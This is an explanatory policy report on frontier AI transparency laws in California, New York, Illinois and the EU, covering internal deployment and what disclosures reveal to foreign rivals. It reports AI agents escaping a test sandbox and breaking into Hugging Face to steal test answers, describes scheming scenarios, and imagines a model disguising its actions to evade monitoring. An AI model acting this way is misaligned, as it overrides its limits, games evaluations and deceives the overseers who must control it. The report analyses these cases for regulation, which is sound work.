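# AI transparency laws and what they tell foreign rivals

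## Why laws ask about models used inside AI companies

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to describe the dangers those models could pose and what the companies do about them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics. All four also cover models used inside the companies, including some the public has never seen. Some of the information appears on public websites, where foreign governments can read it, and some goes to regulators in confidence.

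The laws apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A legislature needs a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and California's law, SB 53, bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and from 2027 a state department must reconsider the definition every year.

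Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, but writers differ over whether the term still applies once customers have the model too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reserves it for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that are used for sensitive work in-house but are also on sale, and it includes those as well. The wider meaning is more useful because a company may keep using a model internally in the same way after releasing it to customers. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it calls in-house use "internal use".

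### How a company uses a model before release, or without one

An AI company's engineers can use a new model for months before its release, while the company is still testing and refining it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to Stix and colleagues, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. More recently, Anthropic described its model Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average.

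The work that models do inside AI companies includes writing code, generating training data for the next model, running evaluations and watching training runs for faults. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used the company's coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. This work requires access that no customer's chatbot gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists read access to the company's code, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. Staff may also work with a "helpful-only" version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

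AI companies may never sell some of their models. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" Stix and colleagues argue that a company that could automate the work of its own AI researchers, its scarcest labor, might gain more from keeping the model than from selling access to it. They add that if the first lab to reach human-level AI stands to take the whole market, each lab has a reason to hold back its best models and any news of them. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced that it will have no product until it has built a superintelligence.

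The evidence for this forecast is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found only limited public information, most of it about models that were delayed but eventually released, such as GPT-4. Their nearest example of a system that stayed private is a code-generating tool that Meta used on Instagram and Facebook, which is far from a frontier model. But even a delay is a problem for regulators, because a rule that applies only from release doesn't cover the months of internal use before it.

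### Why legislators want to know

California came to that view after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have mandated safety protocols and audits. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the reports on internal use in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing that September, because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", while the reports companies publish at release cover only released models.

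Stix and colleagues describe how a model that no customer uses could still cause harm. In their scenario, a company trains a model that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, a behavior researchers call scheming, and the company's tests fail to catch it. The company then uses the model for AI research, perhaps safety research, where the model gains access to computing power and code and can influence the design of its successors. They also warn that a company whose research suddenly accelerated in private could accumulate economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

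These are scenarios, and Stix and colleagues call their own account of internal safeguards speculative because outsiders have so little information. They argue that a company has a strong incentive to make its products safe, since its reputation with customers depends on it, but less reason to do the same for a tool that only employees see. There is a little direct evidence of weaknesses in internal controls. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. His exercise covered only one company, and it did not show a model getting past the controls.

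The risk of theft is another reason for legislators to ask about internal models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what it produces, so anyone who copies them has the model. Delaney and Acharya point out that training a frontier model costs close to a billion dollars and takes hardware that US export controls aim to keep from adversaries, so stealing a copy could be far more attractive than building one. A thief who wants to catch up with the leader, rather than stay some months behind, has to take the model before its release. A saboteur would also want access to internal models, because corrupted code or data in a model that helps train its successors could pass from one generation to the next.

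The known breaches are smaller than the theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Delaney and Acharya also note that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. The fifth level is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. SB 53 accordingly requires large developers to explain, among other things, how they secure weights they have not released.

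Officials also have trouble finding out about these models. When a product is on the market, a regulator can learn about it from users, independent researchers, the press and competitors, whether or not the company cooperates. Regulators lack these sources for a model used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on-site, and with medicines, whose makers must send trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts. They also describe a circular problem, in which a regulator cannot ask about a system it does not know exists, but only a power to compel information would reveal that system. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the US government knew about earlier strategic technologies because it helped fund and develop them, whereas private companies hold most of the critical information about frontier AI.

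The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers who target unreleased models could end up knowing more about advanced American AI than American security officials do.

That is possible but not established, and officials do have some information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests some frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. The major developers also published safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required it, as California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53. But the legislature objected that some developers did not report consistently or in enough detail. Officials lacked information that did not depend on companies' willingness to share it.

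### Four instruments in twelve months

- 10 July 2025: the EU's code arrives with the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which presents it as a voluntary aid to complying with the EU's AI Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a law that the firm Skadden, in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), offers as a possible template for other states.
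- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- 6 July 2026: Governor J.B. Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, the first of the state laws to mandate independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

The four differ in legal force and timing. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the EU code creates no binding obligations of its own. The code offers companies a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of October 2026 neither has required developers to disclose anything. Illinois's audit and safety framework requirements start a year later. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety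 Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in those states as well as the rest of the country.

### Foreign readers

When SB 53 makes a company post a description of its risk management on its website, people in Beijing can read it as easily as people in Sacramento. The readers who matter for this problem are rivals, meaning foreign governments that compete in AI with the country whose law requires the disclosure, and laboratories under those governments' jurisdiction. Two competing Californian companies are not rivals in this sense. In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China.

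Supporters of disclosure saw early that it could conflict with protecting the models. Delaney and Acharya ask for more transparency about internal models and, in the same sentence, for protection of those models from competitors, hackers and geopolitical adversaries. How far the two aims conflict depends on what a law makes a company disclose, what a rival learns from the disclosure, and whether that knowledge does any harm. The debate often merges these three questions.

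An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. Amendments in late summer 2025 instead required confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among those made to address opponents' concerns. The law as passed therefore does not require developers to put these assessments on the internet, but the confidential summaries could still be stolen from the office.

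How much a rival learns from a mandatory report depends on what it already knows. A foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing from reading that a company uses its newest model to write code and speed up research, because executives have been saying so in interviews for some time. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has announced a target date of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher. An intelligence service might learn a good deal from the date on which a particular training run began.

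The harm from disclosure also depends on what the rival does with the information. Charnock and colleagues consider a company that reveals a large shift of its computing power toward internal use. An overseer would want that figure because it suggests that the company is automating its research. Competitors could draw the same inference and feel compelled to speed up their own automation, so Charnock and colleagues favor sharing such figures privately with regulators or auditors. Their argument concerns competing companies in general, and it is unclear whether a foreign government would react the same way. Secrecy also has dangers, because a rival that has to guess at a company's capabilities may overestimate them. CSET sees a case for "strategic ambiguity" about frontier capabilities, at least for a while, to give policymakers time to prepare, but it also warns that too much government secrecy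 would risk mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

The worry that disclosures help foreign rivals is separate from the complaint that regulation slows domestic developers down. Newsom made a version of that complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, warning of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but failed to pass one. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The complaint is about staff time, delay and legal exposure, which would remain even if every report were confidential, while rivals could still learn from published reports even if compliance cost nothing. Redaction limits what a rival can read but doesn't reduce the paperwork. It may add to it, because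 SB 53 requires a company that redacts a passage to describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and justify the removal.

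## What the US state laws make developers publish or file

SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and report to the state on internal use. Smaller ones must publish a short report when they release a model and must report serious incidents, although the section on fines covers only large developers.

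The revenue test can exempt companies that don't release their models. California would not require Safe Superintelligence, for example, to publish a framework or file any report on internal use unless it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but a company without a product could fall below that too.

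Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 doesn't require a company to disclose how much computing power it has, when a training run began or how much faster its research has become.

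### What companies must publish

A large developer's main public document is its frontier AI framework, which has to cover ten topics. Most of them would apply to any model, such as the capability levels at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply and its use of outside evaluators. The following three bear directly on models that the public has not seen:

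- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally" (item 4);
- its cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights (item 7);
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (item 10).

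A framework describes procedures for the company's frontier models in general, so it can satisfy all three items without naming a single unreleased model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to write in general terms, since precise promises are easier to enforce, and a foreign reader also learns less from general terms.

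The company must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification may interest a foreign reader more than the framework itself, because a company that raises a threshold or adds a security measure has to explain why.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must provide basic information, including the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can include all this in a system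 card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A restricted release counts, even if it is to a single paying customer. The law excludes access given to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A model used only by the company's own staff needs no report, however heavily they use it.

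SB 53 also bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about following their frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation. The ban gives readers, including foreign ones, somewhat more reason to believe the documents that companies publish.

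### What companies file in confidence

California gets its information about internal use from a separate filing. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models in-house. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" and notifies OES in writing. The statute does not specify what a summary must contain. OES's page for the online filing portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute's wording on the summaries and adds no instructions on the contents.

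The wording "any assessment" may leave a loophole, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis published by the legal think tank LawAI, warns that such a rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously if the law sets no minimum. SB 53 limits this somewhat. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk, and a company that promised regular assessments there would break the law by stopping them, though it can still promise infrequent ones.

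The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that the filings could contain information that would threaten public safety if released.

SB 53 also treats incident reports as confidential. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use. OES or the attorney general may pass these reports, and reports from employees, to the legislature, the governor, the federal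 government or other state agencies. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

Employees can also give the state information about unreleased models. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

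From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general has a similar duty for employee reports. OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report does not have to include the internal-use summaries. So few companies train models at this scale that a reader might still guess which one an anonymized incident involved.

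| Duty under SB 53 | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Can a foreign reader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer; yearly review | Procedures on ten topics, including internal use and unreleased weights | Company website | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Framework update | A material change; 30 days to publish | New version and justification | Company website | Yes, apart from redactions |
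| Transparency report | Making a new or substantially modified model available to a third party | Basic facts; for large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | Company website | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | An assessment by a large developer; every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | No |
| Incident report | Discovering a critical safety incident; 15 days | Date, reasons, short description, link to internal use | OES | No, though the annual report gives anonymized totals |
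| Ban on false statements | Making a statement the ban covers | No document of its own | None | Nothing extra to read |

### One unreleased model over a year

Suppose a company with revenue well above $500 million finishes training a model and decides not to sell it. The framework already on the company's website applies to the model without mentioning it, and the company doesn't have to announce that the model exists.

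In February several hundred engineers start using Heron to write code and launch experiments. If the company considers this extensive use, it carries out the review that its framework describes. In March it completes an assessment of the risks and sends OES a summary. OES officials now know something about the risks of the company's internal use, although SB 53 doesn't require the summary to name Heron or give its test scores. In May the company lets an outside laboratory test whether Heron could help someone make a biological weapon. This access is for evaluation, so it doesn't count as deployment.

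The first public sign might come in July. Heron does better on a test than the company's framework anticipated, so the company adds a new capability level with stricter security. It has to publish and justify the change within 30 days. A reader in Beijing could infer that the company has a model at that level or expects one soon, but could not tell which if the justification were carefully worded.

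In September engineers discover that Heron has been disguising its actions to get past the company's monitoring. If this meets the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days to report it confidentially to OES. In December the company is still using Heron only internally, so it has not published a transparency report. By then OES could have received four risk summaries and an incident report, while the public has seen one change to a general document. If the company had sold access to a single customer in October, it would have had to publish Heron's release date, its intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

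### New York and Illinois

New York's law closely resembles California's because the legislature rewrote it after Governor Hochul signed it. When she signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement text (chapter 96 of the laws of 2026) on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

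The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same ten framework topics and the same definition of "deploy", so New York also requires no transparency report for a model used only internally. Large developers must send confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike in California, a developer needs the office's agreement to follow a different schedule.

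New York also gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The office may share internal-use summaries as well as incident reports with other government bodies, and both remain exempt from the state's public records law when it does.

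Two further provisions could affect what a foreign reader sees. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company's major owners, including anyone who holds 5 percent or more of a private company. The office must publish a list of companies that have filed. The list must omit contact details, but the statute doesn't make clear whether it will include ownership information. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring information after an incident. New York could therefore publish more than California without passing a new law.

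Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, starting in 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, along with the familiar published framework, transparency reports, incident reports and periodic summaries of internal-use risk. California's legislators had considered audits starting in 2030 but dropped them to meet opponents' concerns.

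The audits will give foreign readers an outsider's findings about a company's safety practices, a kind of document that neither of the other states requires. The filings should remain unavailable to them because SB 315 amends the state's Freedom of Information Act to exempt certain information connected with the law. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will run the reporting system with the attorney general.

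Lawyers differ slightly on when the rest of the Illinois law begins to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine says the disclosure statement to the state and the whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audits in January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, also puts transparency reporting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2028 for "certain obligations", including the audits.

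### How internal use can escape the laws

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and RAISE in January 2026 and consider them the most explicit attempts to cover internal deployment among the American and European rules they examined, but still find large gaps. One is that neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how long staff use a model, how many use it, how far the company has connected it to other systems or how much the company relies on its output.

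This ambiguity has a limited effect. In both statutes the word appears only in the framework item about reviewing risk assessments, while the duty to submit summaries covers any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not. A company could use the ambiguity to postpone the review in its framework, but not to withhold a summary of an assessment it had already made.

A more serious problem is that internal models can change constantly. Companies release products in versions because customers need consistent behavior, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools whenever it likes. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the company assesses in January and then modifies daily throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. Until the next quarterly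 summary arrives, officials may be relying on an outdated description of the system. Users can also adapt one model into several variants, each for a different job.

Officials can't easily check the summaries either. Both states receive a company's account of its assessments without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides a way to verify it independently. Lying in a summary would violate the ban on false statements, but someone, most likely an employee, would first have to discover the lie. Kwon and Casper note that RAISE lacks California's whistleblower protections. The Illinois audits, which came after their analysis, may make verification easier by giving an outsider access to the companies.

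California also has no register of the companies it regulates. New York's disclosure statements partly solve this, but they identify only the companies, not the models those companies use internally. Incident reports cannot fill the gap because they cover only failures, not normal operation. Kwon and Casper argue that officials need to know what normal use looks like to notice when something is going wrong. The missing detail also limits what a foreign spy could learn from the files.

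### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, and had switched off the safety filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

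Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report any of this. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The break-in injured no one and did limited financial damage, which leaves only the category for a model that deceives its developer, where no harm is required.

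An incident must meet several conditions to fall into that category. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to complete their task, and Arnold and Llerena point out that the public reports did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

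The behavior must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.

They see the greatest difficulty in the requirement that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and this break-in fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The opposite argument is also reasonable, and a court could accept either one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both. The attack was small, but the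 condition concerns increased risk and doesn't require a catastrophe.

The drafting makes such disputes likely. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but under the definition a developer has to report only after it has settled those questions. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators responded to opposition by narrowing some incident categories to cases of actual harm. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures.

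California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. The report would have contained a date, an explanation of why the incident qualified, a short description and a note on internal use. OpenAI would not have had to explain how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had received, how their safeguards differed from those of released models or how long it took to notice the breach. The Public Records Act exemption would have kept the report from foreign readers, but they could already read about the unreleased model's part in the attack in OpenAI's voluntary announcement.

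## What the EU code of practice sends to Brussels

The European Union asks AI companies for much more detail than California does, but mostly about models they put on the European market. Companies send the information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what to send, and a rival would find some of it more useful than anything SB 53 requires.

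The code is voluntary, but the AI Act legally requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from cyberattack and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

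OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and can meet them through "other appropriate methods". A developer that refused to sign to keep its plans out of Brussels would still have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Article 91 of the Act lets the office demand technical documentation and model reports, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*.

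### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted Safety and Security Framework within five business days of approving it. The Framework is the EU counterpart of SB 53's frontier AI framework, and it sorts risks into tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

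A rival would want this forecast because the people making it know what the company is training. But it could be uninformative. Companies may base their estimates on surveys or produce them with other developers, so several could submit the same wide range.

The more detailed document is the Model Report, which a company must provide by the time it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the company gives a high-level description of the model's architecture (the design of the neural network), training method and data, and explains how the model differs from others it has on the market. It also describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This would give a reader some idea of how much AI research the company has automated.

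The company must describe the model versions it uses in-house as well as those it sells. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the report must cover any helpful-only version that staff use.

Under point 4 of Measure 7.3, the company describes the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ from the current ones. The measure also requires a description of every security measure protecting the model, which someone planning to steal the weights might value more than the research plans.

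Measure 7.5 may be the most valuable part for a laboratory trying to catch up. It requires information about developments that materially change the systemic risk landscape. The code's examples include a new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art and a scaling law (a regular relationship between a model's performance and inputs such as data or computing power) that suggests a new way to improve models. They also include better techniques for distributed training, which spreads the work across separate groups of chips. These techniques might especially interest a rival that export controls keep short of advanced chips.

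A stolen report would still lack much of the detail a rival would need to reproduce the model. Most of the technical descriptions only have to be high-level, and Measure 7.5 gives examples rather than a fixed list, so a company could decide that a new architecture doesn't affect risk and leave it out. The company submits the detailed description of the architecture only if the AI Office requests it. Even so, a laboratory that learned which approach had worked could avoid some failed experiments.

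Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when something undermines the argument that the model's risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a material change in capabilities. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will go on the market within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an established reference model. Someone with lasting access to the files could compare each set of plans with what the company later did.

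SB 53 requires far less technical detail.

| Information | EU code, to the AI Office | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| When more dangerous models may arrive | Estimated dates or ranges, with assumptions | Danger thresholds in the public framework, but no dates |
| Architecture and training | High-level description; detailed architecture on request | Not required |
| Use of the model in AI research | Past and expected use in developing, overseeing and evaluating models | Only what the company includes in its internal-use summary |
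| Development plans | Techniques and assets for the next six months | Not required |
| New scaling laws and architectures | Required if they materially change the risk landscape | Not required |
| Security | All measures protecting the model | Public description of practices for securing unreleased weights |
| Regular reporting | Every six months for the most capable models on the market | Internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
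| Model used only in-house | No separate Model Report under the code | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |

### What the public can read

Very little of this has to be public. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as at least as safe as a reference model.

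SB 53 has no necessity test, so a large developer must publish its framework whether or not anyone thinks publication will reduce a risk. Foreign readers can therefore count on getting public documents from California more than from the EU, even though the EU's AI Office receives much more than California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Measure 10.2 of the EU code doesn't mention architectures, scaling laws or six-month plans, and a company would have good grounds for removing them from published documents as commercially sensitive.

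Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects interests including trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against cyberattack and must delete it once they no longer need it.

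Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreements with those regulators that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The drafting chairs want the AI Office to cooperate closely with other jurisdictions, partly because it will hold "unique information" about how companies manage risk. They add that it should respect trade secrets and be mindful of security risks.

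### Models that never reach the market

The deadline for the Model Report limits what Brussels learns about internal deployment. If a company's engineers use a model for six months before its release, the AI Office may receive the report only at the end of that period. If the company never puts the model on the market, the code sets no date for a report.

Recital 97 of the AI Act supports two different answers on whether the obligations for models cover purely internal use. (A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but does not create duties by itself.) Under the recital, the obligations should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company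 with such a model could rely on the exception, while the AI Office could rely on the sentence that follows it. The exception may also not cover a model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, since that work could be essential to the product.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

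If that view prevails, the Commission could act after a model escapes but would have no general right to information about models that have not escaped. Punto Informatico notes that such a broad reading of the Act could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

The code is broader than the official's position. Signatories commit to assessing a model's risks throughout its life, including during development before release, and to continuing to develop or use it only if they find the risks acceptable. The code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. These commitments apply to a company's internal models, but they don't require a separate report on them.

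The AI Office could still learn about an internal model from a report on another one. Heron, the hypothetical model that its maker never sells, would not need its own Model Report under the code. But the company might also sell an older model in Europe and use Heron to improve it. If that use was part of the company's plans for the next six months, the older model's report would have to describe it in general terms. The report would also have to explain how the company's more advanced models may differ from its existing ones. It wouldn't have to name Heron or give its test results. A company with nothing on the European market, such as Safe Superintelligence, would have no such report to send.

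The code therefore gives the AI Office its best information about companies that sell their models, whereas OES receives summaries whether or not a model is for sale.

### The first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. An evaluation can include access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can therefore obtain much more information than a company chooses to put in a Model Report.

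The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies had received questions about security and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission did not send requests to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

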